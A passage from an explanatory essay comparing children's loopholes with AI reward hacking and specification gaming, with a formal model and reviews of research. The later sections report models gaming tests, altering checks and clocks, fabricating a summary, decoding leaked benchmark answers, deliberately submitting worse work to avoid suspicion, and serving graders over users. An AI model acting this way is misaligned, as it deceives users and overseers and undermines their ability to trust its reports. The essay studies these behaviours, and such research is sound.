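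He expects 787 of the uncooperative children to keep hold of the tablet, but only 40 of the cooperative ones, perhaps because they didn't hear. So a child who keeps hold of it is about 95 percent likely to be uncooperative. He expects the other 660 cooperative and 13 uncooperative children to switch it off, so a child who does that is only about 2 percent likely to be uncooperative.

### The girl's decision in numbers

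We can compare the girl's options using these chances and some invented payoffs. Suppose she gives her own interests a weight of 0.8 and her father's a weight of 0.2.

| What she does | Payoff to her | Payoff to her father | Chance of seeming uncooperative | Total if the penalty is 10 | Total if the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches it off | 0 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Lays it on the table and watches | 9 | 0 | 0.40 | **3.2** | 6.8 |
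| Keeps hold of it and watches | 10 | 0 | 0.95 | −1.5 | **7.05** |

With a penalty of 10, the loophole is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 × 0.4 = 3.2. It beats refusing because the girl gives up only a little comfort and greatly reduces her chance of seeming uncooperative. With a penalty of 1, seeming uncooperative matters so little that she may as well refuse and keep the tablet.

Under these assumptions, the loophole is the daughter's best choice when the penalty is between about 1.5 and 13.7. Above that, she does better to switch the tablet off. If her father gradually became stricter, she would move from open refusal to loopholes and then to obedience. More loopholes could therefore mean that he had become either stricter or more lenient, depending on where he started.

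The loophole also depends on her father being unsure whether she misunderstood. If the girl is fifteen, he might expect only about 22 of 1,000 cooperative girls to misunderstand. The chance that she is being uncooperative rises to 0.9, and at a penalty of 10 the loophole is now worth −1.8. Switching the tablet off is still worth about 1.8, so she does that. The words and their possible meanings haven't changed, but her father is less likely to believe that she misunderstood them.

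If the girl has already finished her film, switching the tablet off might be worth 10 to her instead of 0. Its total then rises to 9.8, far above the loophole's. She can still see the other meaning but has no reason to act on it.

People don't always choose the best option, so RSA makes better options more likely but not certain. If the girl chooses in the same way, with *α* at 1 and a penalty of 10, she uses the loophole about 80 percent of the time, complies about 20 percent, and refuses less than 1 percent. Researchers can compare percentages like these with what people do or expect others to do.

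### How well the model fits

Qian and colleagues report that their model captures patterns in earlier data, and that its new numerical predictions agree with new studies of 265 people. The invented example shows how the model can account for what Bridgers and colleagues found in *Cognition*, that people expect loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing carries a penalty. In the model, the girl complies if the goals don't conflict, and refuses if they do but there is no penalty for refusing. A manager who has little to fear from an assistant is like the girl with a penalty of 1, which fits the finding that people mostly use loopholes on their equals and superiors.

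This kind of agreement shows that the model describes people's average judgments well, but not that anyone does these calculations. A simpler explanation might fit some of the same judgments. People might expect the girl who moves to the other couch to get in less trouble just because her mother gets part of what she wanted. In the model, this would raise the speaker's payoff, while deniability lowers the chance of seeming uncooperative, and both make a loophole look better than a refusal.

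In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues planned to deal with such problems by comparing people's behaviour with versions of the model that each lacked a component. An experimenter could also vary only how believable the misunderstanding is. Suppose one mother says "Stop jumping on that couch". Another says the same and adds "or any other couch, obviously", but her daughter hears only the first part. Both girls start jumping on another couch. If the mothers know exactly what each girl heard, they should blame the girls equally. If the second mother thinks her daughter heard everything, the model predicts more trouble for that girl, although both mothers got the same amount of what they wanted.

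Some evidence suggests that deniability isn't the whole explanation. *The benefit of the doubt*, a 2024 conference abstract by Qian, Parece and Ullman, reports that people expect loopholes to reduce punishment by more than naive plausible deniability predicts. In the fifteen-year-old's case, the chance of seeming uncooperative is 0.9 if she uses the loophole and 0.95 if she refuses, so with a penalty of 10, the loophole should spare her only half a point. If people expected it to spare her two points, something other than doubt about what she understood would have to account for the rest.

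### What the model leaves out

The missing part could be humour. Adults expect parents to find loopholes funnier than refusals, and an amused parent may be less inclined to punish. The equation could include humour as a bonus for an amusing action or as a smaller penalty. If a child didn't fear punishment, a bonus could still tempt her to use a loophole for the sake of the joke, but a smaller penalty would make no difference.

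Some people use loopholes partly to annoy the speaker, so a model of their behavior would need to give the speaker's payoff a negative weight. *Social reasoning about social reasoning* describes a similar choice in models of polite speech, where the simplest version leaves out meanness but could easily include it. With a negative weight, a listener might prefer a loophole to a refusal even when the loophole was certain to cause more trouble.

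Moral cases are harder to add. Parece and colleagues found that loopholes lose most of their advantage over refusals when the person is doing something wrong, such as stealing a neighbour's package. Raising the penalty, *k*, to reflect that theft matters more than a noisy kitchen would increase the loophole's advantage instead. With the chances in the tablet example, a penalty of 10 gives the loophole an advantage of 5.5 points in expected trouble, and a penalty of 20 would give it 11.

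Adding the same fixed punishment for theft to both actions wouldn't work either, because the loophole's advantage would stay the same. The advantage would shrink only if the observer found the loophole less innocent. That might be reasonable, because few cooperative people told to return a stolen package would think they could take a different one. The ratings could also have bunched together near the top of the scale. Otherwise, people must be punishing moral loopholes for something the equation leaves out, such as the insult of the pretence.

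The equation also treats each request as the only one. A father who has seen the tablet trick before is no longer naive. Suppose he now expects 700 of 1,000 uncooperative children to lay the tablet on the table, instead of 200, and still expects 300 of the cooperative ones to do it by mistake. The chance that his daughter is being uncooperative rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and at a penalty of 10 the loophole is worth only 0.2, so she would do better to switch the tablet off.

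He might also trust her less the next time she really does misunderstand. A child who thought this far ahead would save her loopholes for requests she particularly disliked, or for adults who didn't know her well. To predict this, a model would have to include her reputation and how much she cares about future requests.

The model also doesn't explain something more basic, which is where the other meanings come from. Somebody had to think of the second and third rows in the table of things that "put the tablet down" could mean. Experiments on RSA usually provide the options, as with the three shapes and the handful of words for them. At home, the girl has to notice that "down" could refer to the table. The equation explains why she might choose this meaning once she has thought of it, but not why she thought of it when another child didn't.

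Finding a second meaning for an instruction could be the hardest step for children. A five-year-old who suggests throwing the peas away has most of the inputs the equation needs, but not that second meaning.

Bridgers and colleagues suggested in 2021 that development could change what prompts a child to search for a loophole, how many meanings she can generate, how well she can suppose something she doesn't believe, or how she plans with other people in mind. Each possibility would produce different mistakes. A child who couldn't generate meanings would refuse or comply, but should recognise a loophole when someone else used one. A child who didn't understand deniability might find a second meaning but see no point in using it.

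Four-year-olds may be like the second child, if they expect a loophole to cause as much trouble as a refusal. If 0.95 replaces 0.4 in the tablet example, the loophole's value at a penalty of 10 falls to −2.3. That is worse than refusing, since the girl has given up some comfort and gained nothing, and much worse than switching the tablet off. A child who reasoned like this would have no reason to use loopholes until she learned that adults sometimes give the benefit of the doubt, which would fit parents' reports that loopholes begin at five or six.

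A child may not need to imagine an observer's thoughts to learn that a loophole makes her father less cross than a refusal does. In the model, she thinks about an observer, who thinks about a child, who thinks about what her father meant. Goodman and Frank review games that required deeper reasoning than basic RSA. Adults tended to do no better than chance in them, although a later experiment found signs of such reasoning in about 15 percent of participants. A five-year-old is unlikely to do better. She could instead have noticed that her father was less cross when she put the tablet on the table than when she wouldn't let go of it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could have an unfamiliar adult make a new kind of request, so that the children had no past reactions to go by.

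## Whether AI systems know what was meant when they game a task

A language model might take a shortcut because training rewarded similar ones, whether or not it could have worked out what its user wanted. A child might likewise use a loophole just because they have noticed that people react better to loopholes than to refusals. Researchers have tried to find out what models know by asking them about loopholes and by observing what they do when using one would be rewarded.

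### Judging and inventing loopholes in 2023

In their workshop paper, Murthy and colleagues gave six language models the same twelve stories they had used with children. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5, a small version of Tk-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT. GPT-3, InstructGPT and the two larger Flan-T5 models all predicted that using a loophole would cause less trouble than refusing and more than complying, much as children do.

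The models were worse at inventing loopholes, and none came close to the eight- and nine-year-olds. GPT-3 produced about as many refusals as loopholes, while InstructGPT and the largest Flan-T5 produced more refusals than loopholes, as the five-year-olds did. Some answers made little sense. In one, a boy only tells his mother that his jacket was still off as he went to the door, so it is unclear whether he ever wore it. About one answer in ten involved hiding or pretending. The models did best with stories about common physical actions, such as jumping on the furniture, averaging 7.5 loopholes per story. They produced only one or two when the loophole depended on a quantity or on an unusual use of an object.

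For their longer 2023 paper, Murthy and colleagues added a larger Tk-Instruct and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They compared all eight models with adults on 36 stories, asking how upset and amused the speaker would be as well as how much trouble the character would be in. Most of the models predicted less trouble for loopholes than for refusals, although many expected even obedient characters to get into some. Fewer could predict how upset the speaker would be, and none reliably rated loopholes as funnier than refusals.

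The humour result counts against the models less than it seems to. Adults found loopholes only slightly funny, and three of the models leaned the same way. With 36 stories per model, the test could easily have missed a difference that small.

When asked to invent loopholes, GPT-3.5 succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for adults. GPT-3 came next, with slightly more loopholes than refusals. The other models mostly wrote refusals, lies, attempts to negotiate or irrelevant text.

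Murthy and colleagues warned that any specific statement about the state of language models would probably be out of date by the time anyone read it, and their own results now are. By 2025, researchers were finding models that used loopholes themselves, rather than just inventing them for a character in a story.

The larger Flan-T5 models sensibly ranked how much trouble different responses would cause, but they mostly wrote nonsense when asked for a loophole. A system can therefore predict how people will react to a loophole without being able to find one. Its predictions may not require much understanding of the speaker. A model that has read many stories about disobedient children could learn that ignoring a parent goes with trouble, without working out what a particular mother wanted.

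### Asking a model for some of its gold rings

In the gold-ring scenario, Choi and colleagues gave models a reason to use a loophole by requiring them to keep as many rings as possible while responding to a user who asked for "some". They repeated the test with other items and with quantities from 10 to 10,000.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away one, even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models tended to give more than one. The price of the items made no clear difference to how many any model gave away, although a person would probably be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars. This suggests that the models that kept almost everything were following the instruction to keep as many as possible, rather than considering the items' value.

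To check that the models understood the word "some", Choi and colleagues asked them in a separate prompt whether the user wanted one item or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models, including Llama 70B and Gemini, always answered "more than one". But this prompt left out the instruction to keep as many items as possible. The answers show that Llama could work out what the user wanted when it had no other goal, but they don't show that it did so when it handed over a single ring.

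### Reading a rule whichever way pays

In their second experiment, Choi and colleagues used rules that can be read in two ways. Suppose a tax rule says that anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity" pays 30 percent, and everyone else pays 10 percent. An unmarried client who lives in New York has donated. The client pays 30 percent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 percent if the rule covers only people in Texas who are married or have donated. An agent whose goal is to reduce the client's tax will prefer the second reading.

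Choi and colleagues then swapped the two rates, which made the first reading cheaper. A model that always read the rule the same way would get the better rate half the time, so a model that does reliably better than that must be choosing its reading to get the better rate. They did the same with the rules of an invented card game, and told the model in the prompt to get as many points as it could.

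The table shows the scores of five of the larger models. A score of 50 means the model showed no preference for the better outcome, and 100 means it always got that outcome. The tax scores are reversed so that a higher number means more exploitation in both columns.

| Model | Items given when asked for "some" | Card game | Tax | Said the government would prefer the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
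| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More than one | 70 | 61 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One | 60 | 57 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | More than one | 55 | 56 | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | More than one | 54 | 69 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Usually one | 51 (could be chance) | 58 | 7% |

When the rule had only one possible result, these models gave the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, even though that answer was worse for them. So they weren't just picking the better number regardless of the rule.

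The tax results are still weak evidence of loophole use, because a model that believes it is doing what the government wants isn't using a loophole. Qwen chose the lower tax most often, but it also nearly always answered that the government would prefer people to pay less. Some models justified that answer with the Laffer curve, the idea that a higher tax rate can bring in less money.

The card game avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that models knew which reading of the rule was intended. Choi and colleagues describe their check as asking what the opponent would prefer, while the question in their printed prompt is how many points "the player" would want. Neither question is about what the rule's author meant by "and" and "or", and a rule that researchers made up to be ambiguous may not have an intended reading at all. The game does show that some models can find two readings and pick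 the one that benefits them.

The third experiment used 36 stories from Bridgers and colleagues, rewritten so that the model received the request. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add a single sheet. The models that gave away only one item also tended to choose more loopholes here. Whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate made no consistent difference to the models, although it matters a good deal to people.

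Small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 also chose loopholes in these stories, despite having been generous with their rings. But when Choi and colleagues asked which action the speaker wanted, these models picked the loophole 29 to 41 percent of the time, so some of their apparent loopholes were probably mistakes. The larger commercial models usually identified the intended action, and Claude did so 96 percent of the time.

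### What the models wrote before they answered

Choi and colleagues also looked at the models' written reasoning. In one example, Llama is asked to give away "some" pencils. It writes that the word is ambiguous and interprets it "as the smallest possible quantity, which is 1", because this satisfies the request and serves its competing goal of keeping as many pencils as possible. It doesn't mention that the user probably wanted several pencils. Recognizing this would make its choice a loophole rather than a guess that suits its goal.

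Claude's reasoning in the card game looks more like the loophole search that Bridgers and colleagues proposed for people. Claude reads the rule one way and concludes that it has earned 10 points. It then looks for "any valid interpretation that would give me 90 points instead", finds one and claims the 90 points.

But Choi and colleagues supplied the models' conflicting goals in the prompts, whereas the girl with the tablet already wanted to watch her film. A closer comparison would be a boy whose older brother tells him to hand over as few biscuits as he can get away with. If their sister asks for "some" and he gives her one, he may well know that she wanted more, so he can still be using a loophole. But watching him wouldn't tell us whether he would look for loopholes if his brother had said nothing. To find out whether models look for them unprompted, researchers have to give them ordinary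 tasks without mentioning a rival goal.

### Tests that a model can pass only by breaking the instructions

Programming tasks are useful for studying this because automatic tests usually check the results, and a program can sometimes pass the tests without doing its job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models were exploiting such tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a case in which a model altered the function that tells the time to trick the scoring system, as a runner might tamper with the stopwatch.

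Zhong and colleagues made such behaviour easier to identify by creating tasks that no model could complete honestly. They took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written description, so any program that passes must depart from the description. In one example, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the main experiments, the researchers instructed models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to change the tests or tailor their code to them.

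OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks, which came from real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of a similar set of short, self-contained problems. In one solution, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that it would match two different words in the same test.

Under the definitions used for children, much of this is non-compliance rather than loophole use. A model that shapes its code around the tests after being told not to isn't relying on another reading of the instruction. It is more like a girl who keeps watching her film after her father has said, "Switch it off, and don't just put it on the table."

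Zhong and colleagues also tried looser instructions on a set of short problems with contradictory tests. When they asked for code that followed the description and passed all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time. Those two requests were incompatible, which might partly excuse the cheating, but the rates stayed above 85 percent when the instruction didn't mention passing the tests. Only the strictest wording cut the rates substantially, to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

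It is hard to tell from GPT-5's improvement what it knew before. It may not have realised that the user cared more about correct code than about passing the tests, or it may have realised this all along and stopped only when the instruction left it no excuse, as a child might. The cheating that continued under strict instructions is harder to explain as misunderstanding. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports that o3 often gamed tasks after being told not to, although another model judged the results.

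The more clearly an instruction rules out a shortcut, the more confident we can be that a model that takes the shortcut knew it was unwanted. But a loophole requires a second way to read the instruction, and a clearer instruction leaves less room for one.

### Cheats that might be mistakes

Even in *ImpossibleBench*, some of the cheating looks fairly innocent. In one task, a test required the opposite of the correct behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the test and added a comment explaining why the original couldn't be right. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because they had told models not to change the tests. But the corrected test matched what the software was supposed to do, so Claude arguably served the instruction's purpose while breaking its wording, much like Timmy, who took too many library books but had a bag big enough to protect them.

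In another task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated names for two settings. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority over the new one. Claude wrote code that did this and said it was maintaining "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Zhong and colleagues had asked a second model to look for cheating, and it accepted the explanation. They say it is unclear whether Claude made up the justification on purpose or misunderstood the task.

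The same uncertainty protects a child who uses a loophole. On the larger software tasks, the models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors recognised only 42 to 65 percent of the cheating, so much of it must have looked like honest work.

### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

An impossible task might push a model into cheating that it would otherwise avoid. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, instead gave 13 models tasks that they could complete either honestly or by taking a shortcut. The prompts didn't mention cheating or oversight. Models explained their choice in 72 percent of the cases where they took a shortcut and their written reasoning was available.

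Most of these explanations seem to be about saving effort. In one task, a model had to search a log for certain records. A typical explanation was that checking a nearby folder first would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". The folder held answers meant only for the grading system, but the model may not have known this. A user who just wanted the records might even have been pleased to get them sooner.

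Other explanations are harder to defend. One model had to make a program faster and noticed that changing the number of test runs would improve the reported speed without making the code much faster. It called this simpler and more reliable than rewriting the program. The model had distinguished the reported speed from the actual speed and chose to improve the reported speed. It still didn't say that the user would object, though almost any user would.

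Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe a similar case involving office work. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to complete several small tasks, including summarising an article, but the article file was empty. Claude read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the article says, so no sensible reading of the request allows a made-up one.

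More recent models have made longer and more elaborate attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. Sixteen other attempts failed. People don't usually encode answers that they want test-takers to read, so the model had a strong hint that this was unwanted. Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they were told not to cheat, and then cheat anyway. In those cases, at least, the model had noted the user's wishes before it acted.

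### Knowing that something is unwanted and acting on it

Suppose a researcher shows o3 that it tampered with the clock and asks whether the user would have wanted that. If o3 answers no, that shows it can recognise the problem once somebody points it out. But it could give the same answer even if the user's wishes had played no part in what it did. The question is also a hint, because people rarely ask whether something was wanted unless they suspect it wasn't.

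Choi and colleagues avoided giving this hint by asking about the user's wishes without mentioning anything the model had done. Their results are good evidence that many models can work out what people mean in simple cases. The agents in *BAITBENCH* that reported their shortcuts as successes may not have thought they had anything to admit.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because nobody has yet suggested that anything is wrong. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that was considering how to get past a check during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." That doesn't look like a misunderstanding. But much of the published reasoning is about what the test will accept, with little about what the user wanted, and a model could work out the first without considering the second.

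Written reasoning can also leave out what produced the behaviour. In Thaman's experiments, 28 percent of the shortcuts came with no explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned opportunities for gaming more often after training in step-by-step reasoning, but couldn't tell whether the models considered these opportunities more or just wrote about them more.

To find out whether knowledge affects what a model does, researchers have to change the knowledge or the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much models could reason before acting. All the models they tested gamed tasks more with a large reasoning allowance than with a small one, as we might expect if they were working out how to do it. But in half the cases the difference could have been chance, and the two Claude models gamed tasks at least as often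 with no written reasoning. Claude evidently didn't need to write out a plan first, though it could still have used what it knew about the user without writing it down.

*They Infer What You Meant* instead examined a model's internal activity. The researchers found a pattern that reflected what the sender of a message wanted, and strengthened it while the model was writing its reply. On 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition, the unmodified model respected that wish 65 percent of the time and otherwise tended to offer unrequested feedback. Strengthening the pattern raised the figure to 82 percent, and strengthening it further raised the figure to 98 percent.

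The model had apparently picked up what the sender wanted but often made too little use of it, like the guest who absent-mindedly answers "Yes" to "Can you pass the salt?" If a model games a task in this way, it knew what the user meant but didn't decide to ignore it. The experiment can't show how often gaming happens like this, though, because it didn't give the model a competing goal.

The best evidence that models act on beliefs about what people want comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained models on invented documents describing what two authorities wanted, so that the models would learn these preferences as background knowledge. For example, a model might learn that OpenAI's leaders wanted it to keep its promises, while the grader wanted it to finish the task. The researchers then gave it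 a task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

In tests, versions of o3 from different points in a training run without safety training often did what they believed the grader wanted, even when they believed that users or developers wanted something else. Rogero adds that later versions favoured the grader more. The tests measure how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, so they come much closer to finding a cause than reading the model's explanations does.

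But these models were acting on what they believed about the grader, which is different from exploiting what they knew about the user's meaning. A similar experiment could test that directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that people who ask for "some" rings are happy with one, and another copy to believe that they want several, then tell both to keep as many rings as possible. If both copies give away just one ring equally often, what they believe the user wants doesn't affect their choice. If the second copy tends to give away more rings, the user's wishes do affect its choice, and when it still gives away only one, the goal of keeping rings has probably outweighed them.

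### How much of the bridge argument survives

The comparison with a fallen bridge still holds for the boat in the lagoon, but no longer for language models in general, since many can describe what a user probably meant, and some mention the user's instructions before breaking them.

Even if a model knows what its user wants, that knowledge may have nothing to do with why it took a shortcut. The model that invented a summary of a missing article could surely have said that its user wanted a real one, but we don't know whether knowing this affected its choice. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat might learn more from examining the scoring program, which accepted any answer in the right format, than from asking the model what it had understood.

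This approach would miss part of why the o3 versions that followed the grader acted as they did. Their behavior depended partly on what they believed the grader wanted, so an engineer couldn't fully predict it from the task and the scoring rule alone. An engineer checking a bridge can look only at the loads and the steel because the bridge's behavior doesn't depend on beliefs about the inspector.

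## Whether the behaviour comes from the same source in children and in AI systems

The girl who lays her tablet on the table wants to finish her film without making her father cross. Nothing suggests that the boat in the lagoon wanted to evade anything, but its training still led it to a trick at least as blatant as hers. Language models are harder to classify. They take requests from people, as the girl does, but like the boat's, much of their behaviour comes from training that rewarded some attempts and not others.

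### The comparison, element by element

| Element | A child using a loophole | The circling boat | A language model gaming a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | The wording of a request | The points for hitting targets | The wording of a prompt, or a test that checks its work |
| Competing goal | The child's own, such as watching a film | None | One from the prompt, or a tendency that training rewarded |
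| Social penalty | Anger, punishment and lost trust | None | A lower score in training |
| Audience | A parent, who usually made the request | A scoring rule | A program, a monitor or a person, often not the one who made the request |
| Deniability | "I thought you meant the table" | None | Sometimes a justification, sometimes concealment |
| Play and humour | The joke can be part of the point | None | None that anyone has shown |
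| Number of trials | Often a single request | A great many attempts in training | A single attempt in use, after a great many in training |

The boat had no goal that competed with its instructions. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) explains that a reward function is only a stand-in for what the designers want, but for the model it is the objective.

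LaCroix also describes children as proof that people can pass on their values to intelligent beings they don't fully control, and attributes much of this to language. If the girl lays her tablet on the table, her father can explain what he meant and she can argue with him, whereas the boat's designers could only change how it earned its reward.

A parent who catches a child using a loophole may stay annoyed all evening and trust her less the next day. Training has no obvious equivalent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a loop that runs many instances of one model, carries those whose actions earned a reward into the next round, and drops the rest. A dropped instance has no further dealings with whoever judged it. The paper models this process using only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, and leaves out who is judging and why. In a test environment, the judge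 may be a program that checks only whether the agent finished the task, so finishing earns a reward even where a person would have objected.

The father makes the request and decides how cross to be about the response. With a language model, one person may make the request while a separate, usually automated, grader scores the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3. Asked for a random odd number, the model noticed some stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. This wasn't a loophole, since 4 isn't odd on any reading. The model disregarded the person who had asked and tried to satisfy the supposed grader instead. The girl might do the same if her grandmother were paying her by the hour to keep watching.

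Some models also seem to consider what a judge will believe. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the o3 experiments, Anthropic has described a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is a lot like worrying about being caught. But the model hid what it had done, like the nine-year-old who played his Game Boy under the covers, while the girl with the tablet acts in plain view and uses her father's words as an excuse.

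Humour is the weakest part of the comparison. If people gave higher ratings to answers with jokes, training on those ratings could make a model joke more, but that wouldn't show that it found anything funny.

### A choice or a habit

Suppose a boy whines for sweets in a supermarket, and his father buys some to keep him quiet. After a few trips, the boy may whine at every checkout without planning to. Or he may work out that his father hates public scenes, and whine only when there is a queue. Someone who watched a single trip couldn't tell which had happened.

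The difference would appear if the father announced that he would never buy sweets again. A boy who was whining in order to get sweets, and who believed him, would stop or try something else. A boy who whined out of habit would probably go on for a while, because the habit doesn't depend on what he expects to get.

AI systems can also game a task in either way. Højmark and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped and does so every time out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. A different model might work hard to make certain tests pass because it believes they determine its reward. If it came to believe those tests no longer counted, it would put its effort elsewhere.

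A child's loophole usually looks more like a choice than an AI system's specification gaming does. A girl who finds a second meaning in a request she has never heard before can't just be repeating what worked last time. But experience may have taught her that people react better to loopholes than to refusals, so she could have a general habit of looking for loopholes and still have to work out each one.

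### How training strengthens an exploit

Reinforcement learning can produce an exploit even when nobody involved wants to dodge an instruction. Suppose the boat happens to circle in the lagoon in 2 of its first 100 attempts and races in the other 98. Circling earns 3 points per attempt and racing earns 1. In each later round, each behaviour's share of the attempts equals its share of the points in the previous round. Circling earned 6 of the first 104 points, so it makes up about 6 percent of attempts in the second round. Over the next five rounds, its share rises to 16, 36, 62, 83 and 94 percent.

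The rule behind these numbers is:

*p′ = p × r / r̄*

Here *p* is the exploit's share of attempts, *p′* is its share in the next round, *r* is what the exploit earns, and *r̄* is the average reward over all attempts. Another way to write the same rule is:

*p′ − p = Cov(exploit, reward) / r̄*

The covariance, *Cov*, measures how strongly the exploit is associated with high rewards. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. Real training adjusts a network's parameters instead of copying whole attempts, but it also makes more highly rewarded behaviour more common. Neither formula has a term for motive.

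In this example, training cannot reinforce an exploit that never occurs, however much reward it would earn. The boat therefore had to enter the lagoon by chance before training could reward it for circling, whereas the girl can think of laying her tablet on the table before she has ever done it.

A behaviour can spread during training even if it has no effect on reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, starting with a simple program that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The researchers rewarded good actions and gave some actions an extra trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions and less common when it tended to accompany poorly rewarded ones. A model's tone when it explains a shortcut might spread in the same way, so a brazen or apologetic tone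 is poor evidence of the model's attitude.

Language models can also learn exploits through training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, including a misleading measure of success, a reward the model could tamper with, and grading done by the model itself. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

### Children who game rewards

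Children do something similar when adults offer them rewards. Brian Christian gives two examples in his 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his young daughter for sweeping up some crumbs, and she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again for more praise. The economist Joshua Gans offered his daughter a treat whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she gave him a lot of water so that he would need to go more often.

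Each girl exploited what her father rewarded rather than an ambiguity in what he said. One father praised his daughter for sweeping when he presumably wanted a clean floor, so she could earn the same praise twice by putting the crumbs back and sweeping them up again. The crumbs are much like the boat's targets, except that the targets came back by themselves. If her father had also complained whenever crumbs landed on the floor, the trick would have gained her much less.

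Griffiths's daughter may not have known that she was defeating her father's purpose. A small child who hears "Good sweeping!" could reasonably conclude that her father likes to see her sweep. In that case she was more like the boat than the girl with the tablet, who knows that her father wants it off. Gans's daughter was older and could presumably see that her father didn't want extra trips to the toilet.

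These stories resemble AI training more than loopholes do, because the child exploits a reward and doesn't need an excuse. But they don't show a habit built up over many attempts. Gans's daughter had to understand that drinking water makes people need the toilet, and both girls seem to have expected a reward and arranged to get it. A model that works out what its grader will reward is acting more like the girls than the boat was.

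Both are also stories parents told about their own children, and parents remember the funny ones. The coin game with children aged 8 to 10 is better evidence that rewards can form a habit, since early rounds that rewarded truth-telling probably made it habitual. But the children had learned a good way to play those rounds, not an exploit.

A controlled version of the crumbs story would be easy to run. An experimenter could give 50 children a sticker each time they put a block in a box, and give another 50 a sticker for every minute the floor stays clear. If only the first group took blocks out to put them back in, the reward would be the likely cause. The experimenter could then say there were no more stickers. Children who had been planning how to earn stickers should stop at once, while those who had formed a habit might carry on for a while.

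### What a model believes its grader wants

The o3 experiments used a similar idea to find out whether a trained model has anything like a motive to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,000 invented documents in which graders preferred double marks and users preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

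*Grader gap = D₁ − D₂*

*D₁* is how often the first copy used double marks, and *D₂* is how often the second did. If these were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and its users would have a gap of about zero.

The researchers taught these preferences through documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested. GPT-5.5 suspected this and wrote its program the way users preferred.

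A simpler experiment had failed because the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style of programming, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore made the grader's preference conflict with someone else's.

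Across 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over o3's training. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, the gaps between them changed comparatively little. So o3 wasn't just becoming more obedient to any authority it had learned about.

The researchers tested whether o3 would break a promise to a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The table shows how often it did.

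| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was given any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, making the model keep its promise nine times out of ten. The early version broke its promise much less often under both beliefs than it had originally, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying official reports, gave similar results.

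To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The grader gap was 86 points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to hack rewards only weakly.

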